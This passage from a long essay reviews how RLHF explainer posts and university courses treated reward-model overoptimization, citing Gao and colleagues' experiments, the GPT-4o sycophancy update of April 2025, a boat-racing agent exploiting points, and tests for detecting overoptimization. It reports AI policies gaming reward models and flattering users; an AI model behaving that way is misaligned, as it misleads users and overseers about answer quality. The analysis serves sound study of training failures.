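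- **The reward model.** Many different scoring rules can fit the same comparison data, and some of them fail on new answers. A single score also can't represent people who want different things, so the majority's view wins.
- **The policy.** Even with correct rewards, a policy can behave badly in situations that training didn't cover.

They saw training the reward model and policy together as another problem, because the policy learns to write the answers on which the reward model is least accurate.

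The survey also shows how comparisons can mislead even when every labeler is honest. Suppose answer A is always worth 1. Answer B is worth 10, but labelers recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though labelers value B at 4 on average.

Casper and colleagues called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if fully solving it would take another method. They classed reward hacking as fundamental and the difficulty of evaluating reward models as tractable, but acknowledged that the distinction was not sharp. Their evidence on reward hacking came mostly from earlier work, including the OpenAI papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022. The survey made the problems much easier to look up, but an author who followed the research could have described reward hacking without it.

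In October 2023, as Raschka and Wolfe were writing, Singhal and colleagues published *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF. They found that much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, and that training on a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. OpenAI had reported the bias towards length three years earlier, but *A Long Way to Go* showed how much of RLHF's apparent success it could explain.

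### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

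OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

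OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy, which none of them specifically measured. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

This is strong evidence that a known failure can reach a widely used product, but weaker evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once and gave no measurements. Without a curve of score against quality, nobody outside the company can tell whether the policy was overoptimised or the rewards favoured flattery from the start. The episode closely resembles the copying summarisers of 2019, because users' approval was part of both the training signal and the test. Casper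 and colleagues had warned that failures in training and evaluation would coincide when both relied on human approval.

### Reward models in recent tests

Developers now test reward models on benchmarks, which check whether a model scores better answers above worse ones, but a good benchmark score does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares benchmark scores with results from using the reward models. Six of its reward models suited the policy well because they came from the same model family and had been trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests. Reward models that came from a different family or had been trained on different prompts could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but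 worse when used for PPO.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a similar gap for reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences. It compared each benchmark's ranking of reward models with their ranking after PPO, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two earlier benchmarks scored 0.03 and 0.14, and the paper's own scored 0.37, which is better but still weak.

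Reward models still pick up accidental cues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. That is a single case, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls overoptimization "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. It reports similar overoptimization with Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete. It also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

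*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the 2022 experiment, but with much larger models. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. That maximum grew roughly in line with the square root of log M, which increases by only about 40% when M rises from a thousand to a million.

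Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why more optimisation can't make up for too little data. If K is the KL divergence a developer allows, the possible gain is roughly proportional to the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no more true reward and risks overoptimisation. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The exact formula is less certain, since log M without the square root fitted some of the results almost as well. They used an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

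## How much did each post say about reward-model failure?

Gao and colleagues published their measurements of overoptimization on 19 October 2022, before any of the explainers appeared. Of the seven posts in the table, only AssemblyAI's from December 2022 both names the problem and warns that the KL penalty has limits. Huyen and the Hugging Face writers explain that a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes, but they present the penalty as the remedy. The three latest posts cover the problem least, although researchers had published more about it by then.

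| Post | The reward model can be wrong | Training exploits its errors | Quality can fall while the score rises | The KL penalty may not prevent this | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, December 2022 | Yes | Yes, in one sentence | Only as gibberish | No | No |
| AssemblyAI, December 2022 | Yes | Yes, with a link to an example | Implied | Yes, with a link to a preprint | No |
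| Huyen, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Implied | No | No |
| Interconnects, June 2023 | Yes | Only a hint | No | Penalty not mentioned | Partly |
| Ramponi, probably August 2023 | One word, "hypothetically" | No | No | Penalty not mentioned | No |
| Ahead of AI, late 2023 | No | No | No | No | No |
| *The Story of RLHF*, late 2023 | In a footnote | No | Only for an older metric | No | No |

None of the writers describes the full pattern that OpenAI found, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while people like the answers more at first and then less. Huyen writes that responses with extremely high scores "might not be good responses", which implies a gap between score and quality but not that further training can widen it.

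### Changes since publication

Some of these pages have changed, so it is harder to know what their first readers saw. Hugging Face published its post on 9 December 2022 and later revised it. The sentence about gibberish is in the same paragraph as the corrected account of the KL penalty, so its wording may not be original. The page also doesn't show when Gao and colleagues' paper was added to the reading list.

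AssemblyAI's December post now links to Ramponi's later piece, so someone has edited it too. Its warning about overoptimization could be a later addition, but the passage mentions nothing that happened after 2022. Ramponi's later piece describes "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that get many different models to produce content they should refuse. Researchers published that result in late July, which is further evidence that the piece dates from August rather than April.

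These edits matter more for the warnings than for the omissions, because people who revise a post are more likely to add a warning than to delete one. If the current page has no warning, the original probably had none either. Whoever added Llama 2 to Hugging Face's reading list did not add the survey of RLHF's problems that Casper and colleagues published the same month, July 2023.

The date of Ramponi's later piece makes little difference here, because the OpenAI papers of 2020 and 2022 were available in both April and August, and he had already written about overoptimization.

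### Failures that look like normal answers

Most of the failures that researchers had documented by then produced readable text. The 2019 summarisation models copied accurate sentences, and the 2020 models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models did. A reader who knew only Hugging Face's sentence about gibberish would expect a failing policy to be easy to spot, but checking for gibberish would have caught neither of these failures.

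Huyen explains the cause better. She points out that a prompt has a huge number of possible responses, most of which were not in the reward model's training data. The reward model may mistakenly give some of these an extremely high score, and the policy will then learn to produce them. This matches the main cause Gao and colleagues proposed, answers unlike those in the comparison data.

Huyen's phrase "by mistake" suggests scattered accidents on strange text, but reward models also make consistent errors on ordinary text, such as scoring longer answers too highly. A policy can exploit such errors on almost every prompt. Huyen's explanation also leaves out labelers' mistakes, although her post contains a possible example. She reports that labelers preferred InstructGPT even though it made things up more often than the SFT model, but she doesn't connect this with the reward model's reliability.

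In AssemblyAI's December post, Ramponi writes that a policy can learn to repeat patterns that score highly "for some unknown reason", and calls the result an "over optimized policy". He links to a table of examples in an OpenAI paper, probably the misspelled Reddit summaries from 2020. No other post offered real examples of overoptimised text.

His heading for the passage, "Wireheading-type issues", is less helpful, because wireheading usually means that a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. Ramponi similarly writes that the model can learn to "manipulate its own reward system". In RLHF, the policy finds text that the reward model scores too highly, without changing the reward model itself. A newcomer could picture a program tampering with its own controls and conclude that the problem affects only very advanced systems, when it had already affected GPT-2 in 2019.

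### What the writers expected of the KL penalty

The Hugging Face post says that the KL penalty helps keep the policy's text "reasonably coherent". Huyen writes that OpenAI found the penalty necessary. In Ahead of AI, Raschka mentions the penalty only in a reading list, as a way to stop the policy from straying too far from natural language. Readers of these posts could easily assume that a policy trained with the penalty is safe from the reward model's errors.

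Coherence is a low standard, because a padded or flattering answer is also coherent. The SFT model might well have written such an answer, so the penalty for it is small. Suppose, with invented figures, that the SFT model pads one answer in twenty and the reward model gives padded answers an extra 0.5 points. A policy that always pads, but otherwise writes like the SFT model, makes each padded answer 20 times as likely, so the log-ratio is log 20, or about 3. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.06, far less than the 0.5 points gained by padding. Even with a β of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.3.

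In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe writes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a policy produces only a few kinds of output, and keeps summaries similar to those "seen during training". The second purpose comes close to the real reason for the penalty, because a reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. Wolfe doesn't explain what happens when the policy produces text unlike that data.

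Ramponi's December post is the exception. He calls the penalty a "patch" and links to a preprint on its limitations, but doesn't explain them. Readers wouldn't learn from the post that the penalty works much like stopping the run early, so the developer still has to work out when to stop.

### How a developer could notice

None of the posts describes a test for overoptimization, although Anthropic had published a practical one in April 2022. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, from the course that accompanies his book, explains the test. Anthropic's researchers split their comparison data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of them and scored its answers with both.

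Scores from both reward models should rise if the policy is really improving, but if it is exploiting quirks of the model it trains against, that model's score should rise faster. Lambert's book reports that gains stopped carrying over to the second model after about 150,000 training samples. The test needs no new labels, but it can't reveal errors that both models learned from the same labelers. If those labelers favoured flattery, both scores would rise as the policy became more flattering.

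Hugging Face's reading list includes the Anthropic paper, but describes it only as detailed documentation of how to train an assistant with RLHF.

Lambert's June 2023 post for Interconnects gave the most useful advice on detecting reward-model failure. He warned that developers can't judge whether a run is working from one evaluation curve. They also follow automatic benchmarks and ask labelers to judge the policy's answers as it learns. OpenAI had caught the problem in 2020 by collecting fresh human judgements. But Lambert didn't tell readers to look for a reward-model score that keeps rising while labelers' approval falls.

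He also wrote that each step of RLHF has trouble with inputs unlike those it has seen, and wished "good luck" to anyone using a preference model they didn't know well. He said, sensibly, that the preference model must cover all the kinds of text the policy will need, and that the training prompts must match what the preference model covers. But he also repeated the claim that RLHF "extracts the information from the preference model", and said nobody had documented well how quickly this happens. After a certain point, more training mostly extracts the preference model's errors, but a reader could conclude from his description that it keeps extracting information.

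In his December post, Ramponi also notes that labelers' biases affect both the training of the reward model and the evaluation of the finished policy. If the labelers wrongly favour some kind of answer, the policy learns to produce it and then does well in the evaluation. The same overlap between training and evaluation hid the copying in 2019. He also asks whether a reward model would rank answers differently if someone reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and says that nobody seemed to have tested this. A team could easily do so by paraphrasing its prompts and comparing the rankings.

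Wolfe's advice in *The Story of RLHF* could hide reward-model failure. He calls reward models "surprisingly accurate" and says they can be used both to train the policy and to evaluate a language model's outputs. A reward model can reasonably compare models that weren't trained against it, but when a policy was, a higher score shows only that the training worked as intended, and people may like the answers less. Wolfe notes in a footnote that the final model's quality depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy, but he doesn't warn that optimisation can make a previously accurate reward model unreliable.

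Wolfe had a suitable example in the same post. He notes that earlier researchers trained summarisers to maximise ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, and that this could produce summaries people rated poorly. He presents the learned reward model as the solution. It was a better measure than ROUGE, but a policy could exploit it in the same way. Wolfe recounts the 2020 paper at length but leaves out its experiment showing this.

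### Limitations sections about other problems

Hugging Face's post ends by discussing the limitations of RLHF. It warns that RLHF models can still produce harmful or false text without expressing any uncertainty. It says RLHF is "only as good as the quality of its human annotations", and discusses the cost of human data and disagreements between labelers. It also suggests replacing PPO with newer algorithms.

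That sentence could wrongly suggest that perfect labels would solve the problem. They didn't in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model's labels were correct by definition. A limited set of comparisons can't teach a reward model to score every possible answer correctly.

Hugging Face's post mentions "reward hacking" in its section on software, as one of the things the developers of the RL4LMs library had learned to handle. The post doesn't define the phrase, so readers could take it for a routine engineering matter, like the training instabilities mentioned in the same sentence.

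Ramponi's later piece, *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works (And How Things May Go Wrong)*, covers hallucination, reduced variety, the difficulty of evaluation, jailbreaks and social bias. It doesn't cover a policy that exploits its reward model, even though its title makes it seem the most likely of the posts to do so. Ramponi comes closest in a caption, where he writes that the preference model can "(hypothetically)" identify which response a person would prefer. Someone who read only this piece could think that RLHF goes wrong mainly when users attack a finished model or when its answers are hard to check.

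This is odd because his December post does describe the exploitation. That post now recommends the later piece as an up-to-date review of RLHF's limitations, so readers who skip the older section for it will miss the clearest warning in any of the seven posts.

In Ahead of AI, Raschka says almost nothing about reward-model failure and instead describes six alternatives to standard RLHF. He mostly presents them as simpler or more efficient, so a reader might think that complexity and inefficiency were the only reasons to look for alternatives. He cautions, however, that studies of human preference only partly capture safety and truthfulness.

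He also reports that Meta kept updating Llama 2's reward models, but doesn't explain that as the policy changes, it produces answers unlike those the earlier reward models were trained on. With that explanation, Meta's repeated updates would have made a good introduction to overoptimization.

### Huyen's missing section

Huyen ends her May 2023 post by saying that she had written "another whole section" on the limitations of RLHF, but was saving it for another post because this one had become long. She gives three examples of what the section covered: biases in human preference, the challenge of evaluation, and data ownership. Including it would have made her post more balanced. Overoptimization isn't among her examples, though it could have come up under evaluation.

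She returned to RLHF on 16 August 2023 in *Open challenges in LLM research*, which lists learning from human preferences eighth among ten research problems. She calls RLHF "cool but kinda hacky" and says she wouldn't be surprised if people found a better method. She then asks how to represent preferences mathematically, what a human preference is and whose preferences should count.

Her evidence is mainly about the last question. She notes that none of InstructGPT's labelers was over 65. Of 222 people who answered a survey for OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers, 201 identified as male. She concludes that learning from preferences might be "more of a policy problem than a technical problem".

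She objects to the mathematics because comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much. Meta's labelers for Llama 2 had already marked how much better the preferred answer was, on a scale from "negligibly" to "significantly", and Meta could use those labels in the reward model's loss.

The August post covers the biases from the section she cut, but its discussion of RLHF leaves out data ownership and the exploitation of reward models. The survey by Casper and colleagues had come out about three weeks earlier. Better representation wouldn't solve the technical problem, because a policy can exploit a reward model even when everyone agrees on what they want.

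### Reasons for leaving it out

There were good reasons for the explainers to say little about reward-model failure. Hugging Face published its post nine days after ChatGPT's release, when few readers knew what a reward model was. Someone who only wanted to understand the term RLHF had little need to know about overoptimization curves.

Before July 2023, writers also had to find evidence of reward-model failure in separate papers, and some of it was in appendices. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post presenting Casper and colleagues' survey, includes their observation that there had been "relatively little public work systematizing the challenges" of RLHF.

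Few readers could have run into reward-model failure themselves. Lambert wrote in June 2023 that there were "maybe zero" good open-source options for preference models. In Latent Space's *RLHF 201* interview, around the start of 2024, he still advised most startups against trying RLHF unless it would give them a clear advantage.

Several writers admitted how much they didn't know. Hugging Face's post repeatedly warned that researchers had not thoroughly explored RLHF's design choices, and it described what happens when the policy and reward model change together as a complex open question. Lambert wrote in June 2023 that nobody knew how sensitive RLHF's results were to the details of a run. Ramponi wrote that RLHF would not be a "silver bullet". These warnings discourage overconfidence but don't specify what a developer should check.

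Hugging Face's reading list includes all three OpenAI papers on reward-model failure, from 2019, 2020 and 2022, so a determined reader could find the evidence, but the descriptions give little reason to look. The list describes Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper as one that "studies the scaling properties of the learned preference model", and the 2020 paper as RLHF applied to summarising text. Only the word "Overoptimization" in the 2022 paper's title suggests that reward models can fail.

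Length is a weaker excuse for the omission, because one sentence is enough to explain that if training continues for too long, the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. The Hugging Face post has several paragraphs on software for running PPO, and the readers who used that software were the most likely to need this explanation. Wolfe had plenty of room and had read the relevant paper. Huyen's omission is easier to excuse because she was writing for a more general audience and had explained the underlying cause.

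### Lambert's later account

Lambert wrote about the problem in much more detail as he learned more. In the Latent Space interview, he said that a policy could overfit to features that labelers like, to punctuation or to "weird tokens". He said the KL constraint prevents this and that RLHF "just doesn't work at all" without it. He also said there was little documented work on the subject, but Gao and colleagues had studied it more than a year earlier, in a paper on Hugging Face's reading list, and had run most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty.

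Lambert's textbook now has a chapter on overoptimization, which he calls "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. He also distinguishes it from overfitting, the word he had used in the interview. An overfitted model does worse on new examples, but an overoptimized policy can earn high scores on new prompts because it has become better at producing answers the reward model scores highly. Testing it on new prompts won't reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

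The chapter draws on a July 2023 talk in which Schulman separates three sources of error. A reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly, it may overfit the comparisons in its training data, and training may optimize the policy too heavily against it. Lambert writes that researchers still don't know which errors cause which failures.

In his lecture, Lambert lists signs of overoptimization in early chatbots, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", needless apologies, repetition and flattery. He also discusses Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. He attributes such refusals mainly to the developers' caution and choice of training data, though many people blamed "too much RLHF". He therefore doesn't treat every strange answer from an RLHF model as a reward-model failure.

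Lambert still gives the KL penalty more credit than the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues support. The lecture describes it as the main control in practice, and the book says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization "at a given KL distance". Gao and colleagues found no such benefit, though Lambert's experience with other models and training settings could differ.

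## How did the posts become course reading, and what did teachers add?

Teachers began using the Hugging Face post within about four months of publication. Some put it on reading lists, and others borrowed its structure for their slides. But more of the university reading lists from 2023 to 2026 assign research papers instead. Several lecturers explained reward-model failure better than the posts did, and one described the full pattern of overoptimization to a Stanford class in early 2023.

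### Reading lists with and without the posts

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the Hugging Face post a prominent place. BlueDot's *Unit 3*, the RLHF unit of its alignment course, has four main resources and an estimated reading time of 2 hours 20 minutes:

- an account of the 2019 coding error that made GPT-2 write sexually explicit text
- the Hugging Face post
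- Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method that replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model
- the survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues

Huyen's post is one of 13 optional resources. The list is undated, but it includes a paper about Llama 3, so this version comes from 2024 or later.

The survey supplies most of what the Hugging Face post lacks. The post explains how the pipeline works, and the survey lists many ways it can fail, including reward hacking. But the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, which measured overoptimization, isn't on the reading list, and OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers are optional. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* is a memorable account of the coding error, but overoptimization can happen even when all the code is correct.

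Angel Chang's *Syllabus* for a natural language processing class also lists the Hugging Face post under "Links", beside the PPO and LIMA papers and a textbook chapter. Nothing indicates that students had to read it. The syllabus gives no year, but LIMA came out in May 2023, so the list must be later.

Other teachers assigned papers. NYU's *Schedule and Readings* (2023), for a course on natural language understanding, is the clearest example because the course used informal explainers for other topics. It assigned several blog posts, including *The Illustrated Transformer*, and used a chapter of Hugging Face's online course to teach tokens. For RLHF, it assigned the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the InstructGPT models.

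The University of Edinburgh's FNLP, an introductory language-processing course, required students to read the InstructGPT paper and the 2020 paper on summarising Reddit posts for a lecture in March 2025, and recommended the 2017 paper on Atari games. Stanford listed the InstructGPT, summarisation and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) papers for a class in October 2024. UCSB's CS291K assigned the InstructGPT paper and two earlier GPT papers in April 2026.

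| Course | Year | Explainers on the list | InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, alignment course | 2024 or later | Hugging Face (main), Huyen (optional) | No |
| Chang's *Syllabus* | 2023 or later | Hugging Face (a link) | No |
| NYU, DS-GA 1012 | 2023 | None | Yes, but students could skip some readings |
| Stanford, CS329X | 2024 | None | Yes |
| University of Edinburgh, FNLP | 2025 | None | Yes, required |
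| UCSB, CS291K | 2026 | None | Yes |

None of the six reading lists includes both the Hugging Face post and the InstructGPT paper. Six lists are too few to prove a pattern, but teachers may have treated the post as a substitute for the paper. That would make sense for BlueDot, whose students come from many backgrounds. The choice also affects what students can learn about reward-model failure. Edinburgh students who did the required reading would have seen the experiment in the 2020 paper in which summaries got worse while their predicted scores rose.

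### How a Stanford class used the Hugging Face post

Stanford's CS329X, a course on human-centred language technology, used the post the year before it switched to papers. The spring 2023 schedule lists a class on learning from human feedback for 17 April, with optional readings. In the slides for that class, *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang credits "Nathan Lambert at Hugging Face" and a lecture from CS224N, Stanford's course on language processing with deep learning.

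Diyi Yang numbers the steps as the Hugging Face post does: pretraining, training a reward model, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In both, SFT is an optional part of the first step. The slide on the KL penalty repeats the post's warning about gibberish.

Yang gives the range of model sizes in industry as 10 billion to 280 billion parameters. The lower figure is doubtful and could come from the Hugging Face post's mistake about Anthropic's smallest model.

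Some of Yang's class probably came from Lambert's lecture, which Hugging Face hosted in December 2022. Her slides follow a similar order to the lecture's chapter list, which moves from the three steps to the ways different companies collected feedback from users. She also reports that OpenAI had spent about ten times as much on human annotation for ChatGPT and had modified its RLHF training. She labels both claims as rumours, which was fair given how little OpenAI had published.

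Yang then spends several slides on the limitations of RLHF, explaining that human preferences are unreliable, that reward hacking is a common problem in reinforcement learning, and that chatbots earn rewards for seeming authoritative and helpful "regardless of truth". Most of the wording comes from the CS224N lecture, which Jesse Mu gave as a Stanford PhD student. The same sentences appear in *CSCI567 Machine Learning (Fall 2023)* (Yogatama and Mu, 2023), a copy of Mu's slides that Dani Yogatama used at the University of Southern California that October.

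Mu's slides continue with a line that Yang's leave out: "Models of human preferences are even more unreliable!" Of these points, only this one is about the reward model itself. Without it, students, like readers of the Hugging Face post, could easily conclude that better labelers would solve the problem.

Yang's own additions fit the subject of her course. She asks who provides the feedback, whose values it represents and how culture affects it. She suggests collecting written comments as well as rankings. In August 2023, four months after this class, Huyen asked similar questions about whose preferences count.

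Yang's *Learning from Human Preferences*, the slides for a later version of the course, dates from autumn 2025 or after. The slides no longer credit Lambert, and they explain DPO as well as PPO. For homework, students label their own preferences and then adapt a language model to them. They learn from experience, rather than from a description in a blog post, how hard it is to choose between two decent answers.

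### A better account of overoptimization in early 2023

A transcript of Mu's lecture (Mu 2023, *Lecture 10*, numbered 11 in Stanford's own file) shows that he went much further than the slides Yang borrowed. The slides link to a news story from 9 February 2023, so he gave the lecture that month or soon after, well before Huyen's post.

Mu started with an agent that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The developers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in one place collecting bonuses, crashing into things with its boat on fire, and never finished the race. Mu expected students to object that the developers had just chosen a bad score, and replied that it was even more naive to think a single number could capture all human preferences.

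Mu then showed the 2020 summarisation paper's graph of predicted and actual preferences. The predictions keep rising, but when the researchers asked people, he said, "the preferences peak, and then they just crater". None of the seven explainers covers this pattern in full.

Mu mistakenly told the class that the researchers had removed the KL penalty for this experiment, when they had trained policies with penalties of different strengths. A student could wrongly conclude from this that any penalty, however weak, prevents overoptimization.

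The lecture also contained advice that could give false confidence. Under the heading "Make sure your reward model works first!", Mu showed how often reward models correctly predicted unseen human choices. The largest was nearly as accurate as one person, which he called "kind of a green light" for optimising against the reward model. The check is worth doing, but it doesn't cover the unusual answers that a policy finds later. Yang's slides have the same heading.

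Mu was less convincing on hallucination. He suggested that chatbots might make up facts because RLHF rewards them for seeming helpful, and the slides illustrate this with a news story about an error by Google's Bard. But base models invent facts too, so Bard's error doesn't show that RLHF was the cause.

Other teachers reused Mu's slides for years. Yogatama and Mu's version kept the line about unreliable models of preferences. Stanford (2025) used several of the same opening slides in its deep reinforcement learning course. Yang (2026), now teaching CS224N herself, kept the limitations almost word for word in *Lecture 7*. She also restored the line missing from her 2023 slides, with the label "Reward model over-optimization". Mu had predicted that his slides might look completely different by 2024, but the Bard story was still there three years later.

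Yang's plan for the 2026 lecture allows 20 minutes for RLHF, 25 for DPO and 5 for the limitations of reinforcement learning and reward modelling. Five minutes is enough to explain the graph but not how a developer could detect the problem without asking people.

### What one teacher took from the posts

Ten days after Yogatama's class, Justin Cho wrote the RLHF notes for CS662, another course at the University of Southern California. Cho says he "heavily referenced" the posts by Huyen and Hugging Face, and he recommends both. He praises Huyen's post for its balance of humour and technical detail, and says the Hugging Face post focuses on the algorithm and practical tools.

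He copied some of their weaker points as well as their figures. Like Huyen, he writes that training maximises the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. He also repeats her view that RLHF seems to worsen hallucination. In his notes, he uses her joke about preferring the losing answer in the dog example as a caption, written in the first person.

But Cho also explains why Meta retrained Llama 2's reward models for each round of RLHF, which the posts leave out. He writes that reward models can overfit and can't reliably score answers unlike those they were trained on. He adds that a policy can get a high score through shortcuts, without behaving as people wanted, which is a clear definition of reward hacking for students who may not know the term.

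In his notes, he also admits that after reading the arguments for using reinforcement learning, he couldn't find an account that clearly connected RLHF's advantages to SFT's shortcomings. He suspects that OpenAI found RLHF useful for summaries and then wanted to try it on instructions in general. He summarises Goldberg's three arguments as hypotheses and refers students to Goldberg's note.

### The steps in later lecture slides

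Lecturers still taught RLHF as a short series of steps in 2025 and 2026, but they didn't agree on the numbering.

Vu's slides for a Virginia Tech course, *Instruction tuning & alignment* (2026), use OpenAI's order of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Po's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2026), for a course at City University of Hong Kong, presents a "Three-Step Blueprint" of pretraining, SFT and preference alignment, and divides the last step into the reward model (3.1) and policy optimisation (3.2). This matches Huyen's scheme, though Po could have arrived at it independently.

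Some teachers avoid the problem by using four steps. Daniel Brown's *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback* gives a "High-Level Recipe for ChatGPT" that separates pretraining, SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning. He taught an earlier version at the University of Utah. Linköping University (2024) used the same four stages and added notes on the data and computing power that pretraining and fine-tuning need. Four steps are easier to remember than Raschka's nested lists, and they give SFT its own step. None of these later slides treats SFT as an optional part of pretraining, as Hugging Face does.

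UMass taught more about what happens after the first round of training. Its slides from March 2025 cover best-of-n sampling, fine-tuning on the answers a reward model scores highest, and Llama 2's repeated rounds. One slide includes a question for students about why repeating RLHF works better than doing it once.

Vu's list of SFT's limitations includes versions of all three arguments that Huyen took from Goldberg. Vu doesn't credit either writer on that slide, so he may have taken the arguments, which were ordinary lecture material by 2026, from another source.

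### What later slides teach about failure

Vu gives a better reason for the KL penalty than preventing gibberish. He writes that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. He doesn't mention reward hacking, but students who understand this can work out why the reward model's scores become unreliable when a policy drifts too far.

Brown gives the same reason and adds a second, "Over-Optimization / Reward Hacking," warning that the policy may exaggerate its responses to earn more reward. He also works through an example in which the reward model wrongly scores a harmful answer about making a dangerous chemical at 4.59 and a refusal at 1.23. The model therefore gives the refusal, which the labelers chose, only about a 3% probability of being preferred. Brown calculates the loss as 1.474 using a base-10 logarithm, whereas the usual natural logarithm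 gives about 3.4. The mistake changes only the scale, but it could confuse a student who checks the calculation.

Po names reward hacking as "The Threat" and says it can produce unnatural, sycophantic or gibberish text. Including sycophancy improves on the 2022 posts, because students learn that a failing policy can still write well. But on the next slide, Po presents the KL penalty as the safeguard against "catastrophic over-optimization" without noting that it stops gibberish much better than flattery.

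Weichert taught the subject in a single class of the University of Washington's introduction to AI in August 2026 (*RLHF, Alignment*). The penalty appears only in a footnote, as a way to limit "quality degradation". A slide titled "What Could Go Wrong?" shows a small model that refuses to curse but lists several curse words when asked to explain some. The example demonstrates well how a safeguard can fail after training, but neither it nor Ramponi's later post shows a reward model failing during training.

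Courses at two other universities covered more criticism of RLHF. A University of Toronto slide from early 2025 has headings that match those in the survey by Casper and colleagues, including one for reward models that generalise badly or get hacked. The University of Tübingen's *RL for Language Model Training* scheduled a session on the limitations of reinforcement learning for language models in January 2024, a week after one on its social effects. *AI Safety 101*, an online teaching text, introduces RLHF in a chapter on badly specified rewards, as one proposed remedy with limitations of its own.

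Teachers also added material about the people who do the labelling. BlueDot's optional list includes an article about a Kenyan worker who had to read horrific content for ChatGPT's training, and Weichert uses reporting on the same subject. Yang says in her 2026 slides that RLHF labels often come from low-paid workers overseas. She also shows a test in which a reward model scores the answer "I am from" completed with different country names. The answers are all short and fluent, so if the model consistently preferred some countries, a check for gibberish would miss the fault.

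### Were the posts standard course reading?

The posts were useful teaching material, but calling them "standard course reading" overstates how often courses assigned them. Of the six reading lists, only BlueDot's makes an explainer a main reading, and BlueDot isn't a university. The InstructGPT paper fits the description better, since it appears on four of the six. In lectures, at least at Stanford, Mu's slides seem to have stayed in use longer than the Hugging Face post's structure.

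These records could understate the posts' influence. A lecturer can learn a subject from a blog post and then cite only the papers it links to. Lecturers also borrow from one another, which makes it hard to trace where an explanation began. The University of Mannheim's *Instruction Tuning and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, credits slides by three other lecturers, who had sources of their own. Many students probably found the posts through a search engine, regardless of what their teachers assigned.

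Listing a post on a syllabus doesn't mean that anyone read it. NYU told its students that they didn't have to do all the readings, though the class would discuss most of them. Slides also don't record everything a teacher says. Mu's line about models of human preferences is short, but his explanation of it was the best part of the lecture.

Syllabi and slides can't show what students came to believe, but a teacher could find out by asking a class what it means if a policy's reward keeps rising during training. Students who had read only the Hugging Face post might reasonably answer that the model is improving, as long as its text still makes sense, while Mu's students had heard why that answer could be wrong.

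## Does the three-step picture still describe how models are trained?

The three-step diagram accurately describes InstructGPT and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, the first ChatGPT. Other developers began to change the process in 2023. Published recipes from 2026 still start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but RLHF is now one stage among several, and programs or other AI models do much of the judging that labelers once did.

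### Llama 2: two reward models and repeated rounds

Meta changed the second and third steps when it trained the Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023. In Ahead of AI, Raschka marked the main changes on a figure: a second reward model, repeated rounds of training and an added step called rejection sampling.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict, as when a user asks how to make a bomb. Meta used the safety score as the reward for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. Raschka mistakenly describes the final reward as a linear combination of the two scores. If an answer scored 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety, an equal average would give it a reward of 0.5, but Meta's rule would give it 0.05.

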